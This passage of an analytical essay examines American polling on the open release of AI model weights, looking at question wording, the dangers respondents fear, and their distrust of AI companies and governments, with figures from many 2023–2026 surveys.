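| AIPI, June 2026 | 71% (from "America's enemies", and keeping a strategic advantage) | 17% (freedom for developers, benefits to the public) | 12% |

The fall and rise in the share choosing caution may reflect real changes in opinion, or only changes in the question's wording, which first mentioned bad actors, then enemies, and later also America's strategic advantage. Respondents favored caution by a wide margin in all three versions. These results would be evidence of opposition to open release only if respondents saw it as a way of putting AI in the wrong hands, and no version of the question suggested that.

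AIPI's *AI Toplines* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June, also asked whether there should be a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful AI systems, and 86 percent agreed while 6 percent disagreed. Nobody can provide such a switch for a model that thousands of people have copied. Taken literally, 86 percent of likely voters therefore rejected open release of the most powerful models. If support for open-sourcing powerful models had stayed at its 2023 level of 23 percent, at least 9 percent of voters would support both open-sourcing and a guaranteed off switch.

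Two things weaken the inference. AIPI's statement about the off switch left out any possible drawbacks, and few people would object to such a switch in the abstract. Respondents may also have pictured a single machine in a laboratory, or thought that the owner of each copy could turn it off. A pollster could test this by telling half the sample that published models cannot have an off switch and then asking everyone about open release.

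Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) leaves similar gaps. It covered 1,690 adults, some recruited by random selection and others through online advertising, and 81 percent supported letting the federal government block the release of an AI system found to pose a risk. That power would apply to closed and open models alike, so a person could support it and still want every model that isn't blocked to be open. The published results for this question also contain no unsure answers. When Verasight asked whether people trusted the government or Anthropic more to judge a model's safety, it offered lack of familiarity as an answer, and 56 percent chose it.

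The survey also gives some idea of how familiar people are with open models. Nine in ten adults had heard of ChatGPT, while 31 percent had heard of DeepSeek, the Chinese developer known for its open-weight models. Among people who had heard of at least one AI tool, 3 percent had used DeepSeek in the past month. Many others probably use services built on open models without knowing it, but that would not help them answer a question about open release.

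Supporters of open models have commissioned polls as well. In July 2026 YouGov surveyed 1,275 adults for the Little Tech Association, which represents about 200 smaller technology companies. Later that month the association urged the government not to ban Chinese open-source models. Axios' *Americans say large tech companies have too much power* (2026) reported that 71 percent thought big technology companies had too much power and that 68 percent supported using existing antitrust laws against them. The association's director, Harry Godfrey, concluded that Americans want "competition, not consolidation". Open release is one way to promote competition, but the results Axios reported do not include a question about it. Microsoft and Meta also publicly back open weights, so some people who resent Big Tech might see open release as one of its projects.

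### Why the older results are history

AIPI's 2023 poll measured opinion when ChatGPT was less than a year old and the best-known open models were far weaker than today's. Worry has grown since then. The share of respondents who were mostly concerned about AI rose from 24 percent in AIPI's January 2025 survey to 34 percent in its June 2026 survey, though the first covered a general sample and the second likely voters. The 10-point rise exceeds the roughly 5.5 points that the two quoted margins of error would allow by chance.

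Views of the companies' motives may have shifted even more, and these matter to any choice between closed and open models. In 2023, 68 percent of voters told YouGov that companies calling for strict safety controls were trying to do what was best for the public. In 2026, 9 percent of Verasight's respondents thought the companies' proposals for regulation were mainly meant to protect the public, and 43 percent thought they were mainly meant to benefit the companies. Nearly half of Verasight's sample chose "equally motivated" or "not sure", so comparing the two polls doesn't measure how much opinion changed. Still, voters who opposed open-sourcing in 2023 could assume that the alternative was a well-meaning company. Fewer may assume that now, and some might answer differently as a result.

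All of AIPI's polls used online samples, and none of the surveys that asked directly about open release used a probability panel. Better samples are available. In June and July 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed 1,320 adults from a probability-based panel about AI, including whether they wanted data centers in their area. It had asked a similar number of people some of the same questions in February and March, so it can track changes in opinion with the same wording. Repeating a plain question about open release in surveys of this kind would be more useful than all the direct evidence from 2023 and 2024. Such surveys would still cover only Americans, and people in countries that depend on foreign AI companies may have different reasons to want models they can run themselves.

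### What respondents may have taken "open source" to mean

Even a perfect sample would not help if respondents understood "open source" differently. The term comes from software, where it means that the source code is public. TIME described open-source AI to its readers as companies releasing the source code of their models. Someone who knows that much of the internet runs on open-source programs might find the idea familiar and harmless. But source code without the weights would not let anyone run the trained model.

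People who do not know the term "open-sourcing" would have to guess its meaning from the word "open". Some may take it to mean open to the public, as a free chatbot is. For them, opposing open-sourcing means opposing general access to powerful AI, a much stricter position than opposing downloadable weights. Others may take it to mean that a company is open about what it is doing. That kind of openness is popular, since 89 percent of Verasight's respondents wanted to require AI companies to disclose the results of safety tests on their most powerful systems. People who understand the term this way would support open-sourcing for reasons that have little to do with downloading models.

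Colson described AIPI's question as one about the spread of powerful models to anyone who can get them. Respondents who understood it that way came closest to what open release involves, but that description also makes open release sound most alarming. By 2026, news reports about open-source models were often about Chinese ones, so someone who had followed the argument over a ban might have answered a question about openness with an opinion about China.

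Even respondents who understood the term perfectly could find it hard to give one answer. The July industry letter, in the copy Microsoft (2026) published, defines open-weight models as ones that anyone can "download, inspect, modify, and run on their own infrastructure". A person might welcome inspection and private use but fear that others will modify a model to remove its safeguards, or that nobody can recall it once people have downloaded it, which the definition doesn't mention. Their answer to a single question about support or opposition would reflect only which of these came to mind.

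AIPI's press release does not report asking respondents to describe open-sourcing in their own words, which would have shown what they understood by it. Without that check, it is unclear whether the simplified question raised or lowered opposition. Opposition might have been higher if voters had learned that a published model cannot be recalled, or lower if they had learned that the alternative leaves the model under one company's control.

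## Which dangers people have in mind

People who worry equally about AI may still have different threat models, meaning specific accounts of who or what could cause harm with AI, and how.

Differences in the dangers people have in mind would explain the public's mixed answers if people feared several distinct harms, open release made some of these worse and others better, and people judged release by its effect on the harms they feared. A worried public would then split over open release without anyone being confused. Someone who fears both a harm that release worsens and one that it reduces might even change sides from month to month, as the teacher did on government spending.

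### What open release does to each danger

| Danger | Likely effect of open release | Reason | What is in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse (people deliberately use AI to do harm) | Worse | Users can remove the safeguards, and nobody can cut off an abuser | How much a downloaded model adds to what criminals can already do, and how much it helps defenders |
| Loss of control (AI acts against the intentions of those responsible for it) | Mostly worse | Nobody can switch off every copy | Whether outside researchers with the weights would find dangerous faults early enough to compensate |
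| Concentration of power (a few companies or governments control powerful AI) | Mostly better | More organisations can run and adapt models without anyone's permission | How much this matters while a few rich companies still train the best models |
| Job loss | Neither, or unclear | Employers can automate work with either kind of model | Whether cheaper models destroy jobs faster or help small firms that hire |
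| Loss of privacy | Better for a user's own data | A model on the user's own machine need not send anything to its developer | Whether this outweighs the help that open models give to people who spy on others |
| Deception (scams, faked voices and videos) | Worse | No host can filter requests | How well the filters on closed models work |

The rows on misuse and power are based on the main arguments over release, including NTIA's uncertainty about the added risk and Hugging Face's use of an open model to analyse an intrusion. The rows on jobs and privacy are based on how the technology works, not on measured effects. For example, a clinic that runs a model on its own computers can keep patients' records away from AI companies, but a thief could use the same model to search stolen records.

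Misuse, loss of control and deception are all reasons to keep models closed, so people who disagree only about which is worst could still agree on a policy. Different fears can explain the division over release only if a good number of people fear concentrated power or loss of privacy, which are reasons to favor open models. Others may fear harms that release hardly affects, which gives them no particular reason to favor open or closed models.

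### What Americans say they fear

Seventy-three percent of American adults are concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival (38 percent very concerned and 35 percent somewhat concerned), according to the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (30 September 2026). When asked which worried them more, 52 percent chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent chose autonomous AI agents. Another 2 percent volunteered that neither would harm humanity, and 12 percent had no opinion.

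Fear for human survival is therefore not the same as fear of losing control of AI. Since only 33 percent considered agents the greater danger, at least

73 − 33 = 40 percent

of adults were concerned about human survival without considering agents the greater danger. Some of them may have been thinking of a war or an engineered disease.

The question also merges the two groups whose disagreement matters most for open release. People who fear that terrorists will use AI to harm humanity have a reason to want models closed, while people who fear that chief executives will do so have a reason to want them open. Both groups would choose the first answer, so the 52 percent could contain any mixture of them.

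Many people may worry less about agents because they don't believe that AI can act independently. In an October 2025 University of Wisconsin–Madison survey of 2,519 adults from a web panel, about 42 percent agreed at least somewhat that generative AI systems such as ChatGPT "can only do what humans tell them to do", while 33 percent disagreed (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026, *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*). That belief may have weakened since. By September 2026, most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people (CBS News, *Will AI harm humans?*).

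Between 24 and 28 September 2026, the Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research asked 2,140 adults from a probability panel what the government should prioritise, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that about 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Most also rated economic growth and limiting environmental harm as highly important. About half did so for promoting innovation, and slightly fewer for competing with China. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers on human control, workers and innovation, but differed on the environment and foreign competition.

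Respondents rated each goal separately, so they did not have to say which they would give up. At least about 60 percent must have given high importance to both human control and workers, and at least 30 percent to both human control and innovation. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main concern was losing jobs, including his own, to self-driving trucks. He also brought up the film *Terminator*, in which robots turn on humanity. Open release would not obviously affect the danger to jobs, but it might worsen the danger of robots turning on humanity.

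"Human control" has the same ambiguity as Quinnipiac's "humans". Humans control both kinds of model, since the staff of one company control a closed model and whoever downloads an open model controls that copy. A respondent who wanted AI under human control may have meant control by the public through its government, which neither kind of release guarantees.

### Which harms rank highest

When pollsters list specific harms, crime, privacy and jobs usually worry more people than extinction does. In an October 2026 poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, 73 percent saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems and 65 percent saw a high risk that it would eliminate many jobs. Smaller majorities saw a high risk that people would lose the ability to make their own decisions (62 percent) or that economic inequality would grow (54 percent). ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad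 for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reported that only 33 percent saw a high risk of human extinction. This is consistent with Quinnipiac's 73 percent, since a person can be somewhat concerned about a disaster they consider unlikely.

Privacy ranks at or near the top wherever pollsters include it. In the summer 2026 wave of the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 69 percent expected AI to have a negative effect on personal privacy and data security over the next ten years. The figure was 61 percent for children's safety online, 58 percent for jobs and 51 percent for the accuracy of online news. *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) reports a similar order in an April Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters, in which 63 percent said AI hurts privacy and 56 percent said it hurts job creation.

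Fear of job losses is also growing. Gallup found that 79 percent of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next ten years, up from 73 percent in 2025. Pew Research Center found that 56 percent of US adults but only 25 percent of the AI experts it surveyed were highly concerned about AI eliminating jobs. Similar shares were highly concerned about inaccurate information, at 66 percent of the public and 70 percent of the experts.

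All these rankings come from American surveys. *What does the public think about AI?*, a literature review by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, found that the American and British publics may both be more concerned than optimistic about AI, though results varied between surveys and many people had mixed feelings. That does not show whether the British fear the same harms in the same order. Concentrated power might rank higher in countries that depend on American or Chinese companies for their AI.

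### Do people endorse whatever harm a pollster lists?

Survey respondents can easily call a harm on a list worrying, and most items on such lists sound bad, so high percentages may measure willingness to agree more than fear. A study for the website Clearer Thinking gives this interpretation some support. In October 2025, its researchers showed 403 participants, recruited through their own online platform, information about 16 possible harms from AI. *What's scaring people about AI?*, by Travis M., reports that the average rating was at least "somewhat concerned", the midpoint of the scale, for 15 of the 16 harms. Three quarters of participants had average scores above the midpoint across the whole list.

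But respondents do distinguish between the items. Clearer Thinking's participants were much less concerned about the suffering of AI systems than about any other item. In the ABC poll, hacking and extinction were 40 points apart on the same list of risks. Balara reports that slightly more voters thought AI helped American competitiveness than thought it hurt, and in Annenberg's spring wave 57 percent expected a positive effect on medical research, against 16 percent who expected a negative one. People who agreed with every alarming suggestion would not produce these differences. However, respondents could still be reacting to ideas they had never considered before the survey.

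Open-ended questions are a better test because respondents have to name the harm themselves. Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, In Their Own Words* describes a survey of 1,087 adults who recorded spoken answers between 23 March and 3 April 2026. Their most common worries were a lack of regulation, job loss, and misinformation and deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video). The firm classed a third of respondents as "concerned but mixed". One of the people quoted, a 52-year-old man from Ohio, used AI more and more and enjoyed it, but he worried about misuse and thought it could be very dangerous "in the wrong hands".

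Even open-ended answers depend on the prompt. Slingshot's respondents leaned against the use of AI in warfare in general, but more supported than opposed it when the firm described a specific case in which AI processed targeting data in Iran. The firm's summary also doesn't give the percentage of people who volunteered each worry.

Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025) does give percentages. Between April and August 2025, Civiqs, a polling company that sells this kind of opinion tracking, asked more than 10,000 Americans from its online panel in what ways they thought AI was unsafe. It sorted the answers into 11 categories by the concern each person expressed most strongly, leaving out the few who did not think AI was unsafe or were unsure. The table below groups those categories by how open release would likely affect each harm.

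| Effect of open release | Main concern in respondents' own words | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Makes it worse | Malicious use 14%, deepfakes and identity fraud 8%, AI becoming autonomous 8% | 30% |
| May make it better | Privacy and data security 7%, biased programming and output 7% | 14% |
| Little or no effect | Mistakes and false output 21%, dependence on AI 11%, jobs and the economy 9%, environment 2%, education 1% | 44% |
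| Unclear | Lack of control and regulation 12% | 12% |

This supports the first part of the explanation. People volunteer many different fears, and the most common one accounts for only about a fifth of them. But the largest group, at 44 percent, mainly fears harms that open release hardly affects. A chatbot that invents facts is just as unreliable on a company's servers as on a home computer. These people can be very worried about AI without that worry giving them a reason to favor or oppose release, so they have to answer a pollster's question about release on some other basis.

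Among the rest, fears that favor closed models outnumber those that favor open ones by about two to one, similar to the result when AIPI asked voters about open-sourcing in 2023. The match is suggestive, but it depends on how bias is classified. Bias is in the second row because people can inspect and alter an open model, but probably few respondents had that remedy in mind. Moving bias to the row for little or no effect raises the ratio to more than four to one. The two surveys also covered different populations two years apart.

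Concentration of power has no category of its own. The nearest comments are in the categories for regulation and jobs, where one respondent feared not AI but "Capitalists who want to replace workers with it". People do take this danger seriously, though, when a survey asks about it. Clearer Thinking's participants placed authoritarian control among their top three worries and concentration of power fifth. In a May 2026 poll by CBS News (2026), 78 percent said AI companies were trying to encourage AI's use to give themselves more power, though people can believe this without fearing it.

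The objection is strongest for the fear of monopoly, which matters most to the case for open release. The word "unsafe" probably makes people think of faults and crimes before monopolies. Slingshot asked about particular companies and about military uses, and its respondents talked at length about surveillance and about executives who put profit first. A survey on AI safety will tend to find fears that favor closed models, while a survey on the AI industry will find more of the fears that favor open ones.

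### Do people's fears shape their views on policy?

The explanation also requires people to connect the harm they fear to the policy in question, and there is much less evidence that they do. In March 2026, CBS News surveyed 2,500 adults and found that people who wouldn't want AI to handle their finances or drive their taxi were more likely to say that the military shouldn't use it for analysis. This links a personal preference to a view on policy, but it doesn't show that any particular fear connects them. A bad investment, a car crash and a mistaken military assessment are very different dangers, so general wariness of AI would explain the pattern more simply.

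Differences between political parties also have more than one possible explanation. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's summer wave, 66 percent of Democrats and 50 percent of Republicans expected AI to hurt employment, while 80 percent of Democrats and 58 percent of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Fear for jobs may lead people to want regulation. Or Democrats may be more inclined to favor regulation of any industry and have separate reasons to expect job losses.

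For popular safety rules, people's threat models hardly seem to matter. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86 percent supported requiring AI developers to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. The other 14 percent either opposed the idea or gave no opinion. Even if all of that 14 percent were among the 52 percent who feared human users more, support in that group would be

(52 − 14) / 52 = 73 percent.

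If they were all among the 33 percent who feared agents more, support in that group would be 19 out of 33, or 58 percent. A majority of each group must therefore support the standards. This makes sense because an independent test could catch both a model that helps criminals and one that disobeys its operators. Fearing different dangers can lead people to disagree only about a policy that reduces one danger while increasing another, as open release does.

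Even then, people may not connect their fears to open release. Fear of misuse gives them a reason to oppose it only if they know that users can remove a published model's safeguards. People who fear powerful companies must see open release as a limit on those companies, rather than another of their products, to support it for that reason. Coppock and Green's experiments also suggest that someone whose fear of hackers grew after a major attack might not become more opposed to publishing model weights.

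### What would confirm the explanation

Researchers could test whether people's fears about AI fit their views on open release by asking the same people about both in a single survey. They would first ask respondents to describe in their own words what worries them about AI, then to choose the worst danger from a list. Next, they would explain open release in plain language, including that nobody can take back a published model, and ask whether release would make the chosen danger more or less likely. Finally, they would ask whether respondents supported open release of the most powerful models.

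If the explanation is right, people whose main fear is misuse should oppose release more often than those whose main fear is concentrated power. The gap should remain among people with the same party, overall level of worry and trust in AI companies, and it should be widest among those who said release would affect the danger they chose. The explanation fails if opposition is about equal whichever danger people choose, or if overall worry predicts opposition as well as the chosen danger does.

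Such a survey would need a large sample. When two groups of *a* and *b* people are each split about evenly on a question, the 95 percent margin on the difference between them is roughly

1.96 × √(0.25/*a* + 0.25/*b*).

Suppose that in a sample of 1,000, 220 people chose misuse or deception, as in the Civiqs results, and 100 chose concentrated power. The margin of error for comparing the two groups' answers to another question would be about 12 points, so a real difference of 8 or 10 points could easily go undetected. With 4,000 people, the margin would fall to about 6 points. Weighting would widen both margins somewhat.

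An experiment could show whether fears cause opinions about release or merely accompany them. A pollster would tell a random half of the sample that a model cannot be withdrawn once it is published, and tell the other half nothing. If fears cause the opinions, this statement should turn people who fear misuse or loss of control against release, but hardly affect people who fear job losses. If it changed everyone's opinion by the same amount, it would have raised alarm in general, whatever danger people had in mind.

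Annenberg could run part of this test with data it already has. It interviewed 1,241 people in both of its 2026 waves and has their answers on jobs, privacy, regulation and several other subjects. Comparing each person's answers would show whether, for example, those who expect harm to privacy want more regulation than equally pessimistic people who expect harm elsewhere. Adding a question about open release to the next wave would extend the comparison to the policy on which these fears conflict.

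## Distrust of AI companies and of governments

People who fear the same AI disaster can still disagree about whom to trust to prevent it. According to the distrust explanation, the public's answers look inconsistent because most people distrust the companies that build AI, and many also distrust the governments that would supervise them. Someone who distrusts the companies may want open model release to take control away from them, regulation to put them under supervision, or a halt to building the most powerful systems. People who agree completely about the companies could therefore still disagree about which policy to support.

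### Motives, competence and power

People may distrust a company's motives and expect it to put profit before safety. They may doubt that it is competent to control what it builds, even if it tries. Or they may object to its power because they don't want any private company to decide so much, even an able and well-meaning one. Each kind of distrust is a reason for different remedies, and so is distrust of the government.

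| What a person distrusts | Open release | Regulation | A halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's motives | Lets outsiders check its claims, but the company still chooses what to publish | Makes the company answer to inspectors | Removes the temptation |
| The company's competence | Puts its mistakes beyond recall | Helps if inspectors can spot what the company misses | Prevents the mistakes |
| The company's power | Spreads the power among many users | Puts officials above the company | Leaves nobody with the power |
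| The government | Leaves officials with less to control | Gives more control to the officials | Needs a government strong enough to enforce it |

Distrust of AI companies gives people a clear reason to favor open release only if they object to the companies' power. Doubts about competence are a reason to oppose it, since a company that cannot control its own models should not release them irreversibly. People who distrust both companies and the government have the hardest choice, because regulation and a halt both depend on officials.

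### How widespread the distrust is

Pollsters with opposite interests find similar levels of distrust. The Quinnipiac University Poll found in September 2026 that 45 percent of Americans had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies, and only 3 percent had a lot. Anthropic reported that 15 percent of respondents to its June 2026 survey trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, though it would benefit from a higher figure. Axios reported that fewer than one in five trusted Big Tech to manage AI in YouGov's July 2026 survey for the Little Tech Association. The association wants checks on the largest companies, and its largest funders include Yelp and the startup investor Y Combinator.

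A report by Fathom (2025), a non-profit that promotes independent oversight of AI, is an exception. It found that 50 percent trusted tech companies to govern AI, compared with 35 percent who trusted the federal government. The wording may partly explain the exception, since "tech companies" includes firms whose products people like, while "Big Tech" sounds critical.

Some of this distrust is older than chatbots. Brookings' *How Americans’ confidence in technology firms has dropped* reports that among people surveyed in both 2018 and 2021, confidence fell more in technology companies than in any other type of institution. People who tell a pollster that they distrust AI companies may therefore be thinking of social media or of how companies handle their data.

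Axios' *Americans distrust AI giants* (2023) reported an August 2023 YouGov poll for AIPI in which 82 percent of voters did not trust tech executives to regulate AI. In the same year, 68 percent thought that companies calling for strict safety controls were trying to do what was best for the public. If one sample had given both results, at least half of voters would have held both views. The views are compatible, because people can believe that a company means well and still not want it to write its own rules.

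### Government as the alternative

In June 2026 Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* reported that 52 percent of voters saw Big Tech as the greater threat to the country's future, while 47 percent chose big government. Pollsters interviewed 1,002 registered voters chosen at random from a national voter file. The 95 percent margin of error on the gap between the two answers is about 6 points, so chance could explain the 5-point lead. The change since 2019, when 58 percent chose big government and 35 percent chose tech companies, is too large to be explained by chance. Americans have become much warier of technology companies, but it is unclear whether they now fear them more than big government. Jennifer Huddleston, a technology policy fellow quoted by the Daily Caller News Foundation, read recent Gallup data as showing that more people worry about big government.

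The wording matters even more when pollsters ask who should be in charge. In an earlier Fox News poll, 28 percent of voters wanted the tech industry itself to oversee AI, 26 percent chose state governments, 24 percent Congress and 11 percent the president. Industry came first only because the poll split government into three options, which together drew 61 percent. The Tech Oversight Project (2025), a group that campaigns against the power of large technology companies, asked 541 registered voters whom they trusted most to make policy on issues such as AI. Only 7 percent chose "big tech executives", while 28 percent chose state governments and 24 percent the federal government. Another 41 percent were not sure, whereas almost everyone in the Fox poll chose one of the options. "The tech industry" also sounds more like a body of experts than "big tech executives" does.

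Many voters doubt that the present government is independent of the companies. In December 2025, Morning Consult surveyed 1,800 voters for the Tech Oversight Project, which published the answers in *National Tracking Poll #2512120* (2026). Asked who benefits most when the president makes AI policies, 49 percent said Big Tech and 7 percent said ordinary consumers and families. While 36 percent trusted the Trump administration a fair amount or a great deal to regulate AI in a way that protects the public, 39 percent did not trust it at all. People who think that officials serve the companies may see regulation as another form of company control.

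People who disapprove of how the government handles AI may still want it to do more. In *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report that 67 percent of adults disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI in the September AP-NORC poll, and that few thought either party had an advantage on the issue. About 8 in 10 of those polled still considered it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, told the Associated Press she was frustrated that the administration was letting the companies do whatever they wanted. She distrusts the people in office because they regulate too little, so her distrust is no reason to give up on regulation.

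Nearly half of the Little Tech respondents did not trust any institution on the pollster's list to manage AI, which included small businesses, large technology companies, state and local elected officials, Congress and the Trump administration. Axios does not mention scientists or an independent regulator among the options, and people tend to prefer such bodies when pollsters offer them. In Fathom's 2025 survey, 56 percent trusted independent experts to govern AI, more than trusted companies or the federal government. Some Little Tech respondents who trusted nobody on the list might have trusted someone who was not on it.

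### Regulating AI and regulating business

Americans often tell pollsters that government does too much, which makes their support for regulating AI look odd. For its *National AI Toplines*, the progressive advocacy group Demand Progress polled 2,257 likely voters from online panels on 24 and 25 November 2025. Seventy percent distrusted the companies developing AI to prioritize safety adequately, and 12 percent trusted them. Demand Progress then asked the same people whether they worried more about too much government regulation or too little, first for AI and then for business in general.

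| | All | Democrats | Republicans | Independents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI: too little regulation | 68% | 71% | 62% | 71% |
| AI: too much regulation | 21% | 20% | 24% | 20% |
| Business: too little regulation | 44% | 65% | 25% | 47% |
| Business: too much regulation | 45% | 27% | 61% | 43% |

Among Republicans, 62 percent worried about too little regulation of AI and 61 percent about too much regulation of business, so at least 23 percent gave both answers. These answers are consistent if people see AI as an exception. They may think government interferes too much with businesses whose risks are familiar, but want it to control AI because they consider the technology dangerous and its makers careless.

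Part of the difference may come from the order of the options. In the published questionnaire, the AI question lists too little regulation first, while the business question lists too much regulation first, and some people pick whichever option comes first. In a survey experiment described by Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, people choosing between two proposals picked the first one 56 percent of the time. A bias of that size would add about 12 points to the lead of the first option in each question. Together, the two biases would account for about 23 of the 48 points by which the leads differ, leaving a gap of about 25 points. If Demand Progress shuffled the options on screen, the order would explain none of the difference, but there is no mention of this in the questionnaire.

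Demand Progress also asked who should judge whether a new model is safe. Eighty-six percent wanted developers to meet minimum national safety standards before releasing new models, and 7 percent wanted developers to decide for themselves. The majority did not want a company to decide alone, whether the release was open or closed.

### Antitrust and the wording of power

One would expect people who object to the power of AI companies to support antitrust law, which limits monopolies. In the Little Tech survey, 68 percent supported using existing antitrust laws against technology companies and 3 percent opposed it. Three months earlier, however, Echelon Insights had polled 2,880 likely voters for NetChoice, a trade association for large internet companies. NetChoice's *72% of Americans Want Regulators to Focus on Lowering Prices* (2026) presented the results as evidence that voters considered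 antitrust action against technology companies a costly distraction.

The two sets of results are compatible. Only 13 percent of NetChoice's respondents thought that breaking up large American companies should be a top priority for the Federal Trade Commission, a US antitrust agency. That question measured salience, or how much an issue matters to people compared with others, and a person can support enforcing a law without considering it a top priority. Breaking up a company is also the harshest remedy available, whereas "using existing antitrust laws" could mean a fine or a blocked merger.

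The 72 percent in NetChoice's title supported the consumer welfare standard, under which regulators judge companies mainly by their effect on prices and quality. American courts already apply existing antitrust laws largely in this way. If a single sample had answered both pollsters' questions, at least

68 + 72 − 100 = 40 percent

would have agreed with both. Each sponsor asked a question that many people would accept and gave the answers a meaning that those people may not share.

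Pollsters can also influence answers by describing the situation first. In September 2023 the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator (2023) told respondents that four companies "dominate" AI, and 75 percent then said that big tech companies had too much power over it. Republicans and Democrats answered about the same. The introduction may not have mattered much, since 71 percent told YouGov in 2026 that large technology companies had too much power in general. Neither result shows whether people want that power broken up, supervised or spread through open models.

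### Companies as a check on government

Early in 2026, many people sided with an AI company against the government. In late February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic a deadline to allow the military broader use of its Claude models. Anthropic refused to allow their use for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. On 25 February, Morning Consult surveyed 1,976 adults for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank with technology companies among its funders. According to ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), 67 percent thought technology companies had a responsibility to limit how people use their products, even if the government disagreed.

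Support was lower when the question stated what was at stake. Fifty-three percent said AI companies should be allowed to restrict uses such as domestic surveillance, while 29 percent said they should have to give the military full access. Fifty-six percent had heard little or nothing about the dispute. Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) reports similar results from a survey two weeks later of 1,541 registered voters, nearly half of whom sided with Anthropic over Hegseth.

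Most of these people were not expressing trust in AI companies. When ITIF's pollster asked respondents whom they trusted most on AI decisions, 14 percent chose AI companies, the same share as chose the military, and 22 percent chose an independent scientific or ethics board. So at least 53 percent of the sample wanted companies to set limits but did not trust them most. They may have wanted two institutions they distrusted to restrain each other.

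This has consequences for open release that neither poll covered. Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon only because it controlled the models. If it had published the weights, the military could have run them on its own computers, whatever the licence said. People who worry about how the government might use AI therefore have a reason to want closed models held by a company willing to refuse, while people who worry that the government might cut off their own access have a reason to want open ones. Asking only whether respondents distrust the government would not separate these two groups.

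### Who wants control, and by whom

If the distrust explanation is right, the people who trust AI companies least should want outside control most. Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) tested something close to this in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, using a survey of 1,099 American adults from May to July 2023. Respondents rated their support for slowing AI development and for banning smarter-than-human AI, the data centers needed to train it, and sentient AI. They also rated their trust in governments, AI companies and AI technologies, and how likely they thought AI was to cause harm.

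The study used regression, which estimates how strongly each factor is associated with an outcome among people who are alike in the other factors. The table gives the results in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's scores vary. For example, −0.27 means that people whose trust in AI companies was one standard deviation higher scored 0.27 standard deviations lower on support for slowing AI.

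| Factor | Slowing AI, trust alone | Slowing AI, trust and risk | Bans, trust alone | Bans, trust and risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in government | +0.23 | +0.16 | +0.20 | +0.12 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.27 | −0.14 | −0.11 | +0.05 (not significant) |
| Trust in AI technologies | −0.37 | −0.18 | −0.39 | −0.16 |
| Perceived risk | not included | +0.49 | not included | +0.59 |

People who trusted the companies less wanted AI slowed more, but the relationship is weak after controlling for perceived risk. On the survey's seven-point scale, −0.14 amounts to about a fifth of a point. Among people who saw equal risk, distrust of companies did not predict support for bans. Distrust may act partly by raising perceived risk, since people who think a company is careless have reason to expect harm from its products. If so, the last column understates the effect of distrust. The survey cannot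 settle this because it only shows which attitudes go together.

The figures for government are positive only after accounting for the other factors. Without that adjustment, people who trusted governments more were less keen to slow AI, with a correlation of −0.28. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no relationship.) The sign changes because people who trusted governments also tended to trust AI companies, with a correlation of 0.68, and people who trusted the companies saw less need to slow AI. Among people with the same levels of trust in the companies and the technology, those who trusted governments more wanted AI slowed more. The figures of +0.23 and +0.20 also rest on a combined score, and two of its three questions asked whether governments had the power to regulate AI. With only the question about trust in governments, both figures fell to +0.09.

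Lundgren and Tallberg did not find the same pattern in a December 2025 survey of 14,239 people, recruited from online opt-in panels in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Neither trust in technology firms nor trust in government significantly predicted agreement that AI requires regulation, but seeing AI as a high risk did. The results may differ because the studies measured different outcomes. A person who trusts AI companies may welcome rules for them but oppose slowing them down.

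Their experiment also measured how much people care who writes the rules. Respondents chose between pairs of invented proposals that varied at random in aim (safety or innovation), author (governments or technology firms) and reach (national or international). A proposal aimed at safety was about 12 percentage points more likely to win than one aimed at innovation, while a proposal written by governments was only about 3 points more likely to win than one written by firms. People seem to care more about what the rules are for than about who writes them. American, British, German and Chinese respondents preferred governments as authors, Brazilians slightly preferred companies, and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference.

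*Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026), by researchers at the American policy research organisation RAND, reports a nationally representative survey of 2,000 adults from March and April 2025. Forty-eight percent gave 10 out of 10 to the importance of having a responsible body monitor and oversee the most capable AI. Respondents then chose whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" such systems. The options were the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, no oversight or none of the above.

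The most common single answer was "none of the above". More than half of the people who chose an institution chose one of the two kinds of partnership. Sargent and colleagues treat "none of the above" as having no opinion, which is plausible because the list had no "not sure" option. But some may have trusted nobody on the list, like nearly half of the Little Tech sample, and others may have wanted nobody to operate such systems.

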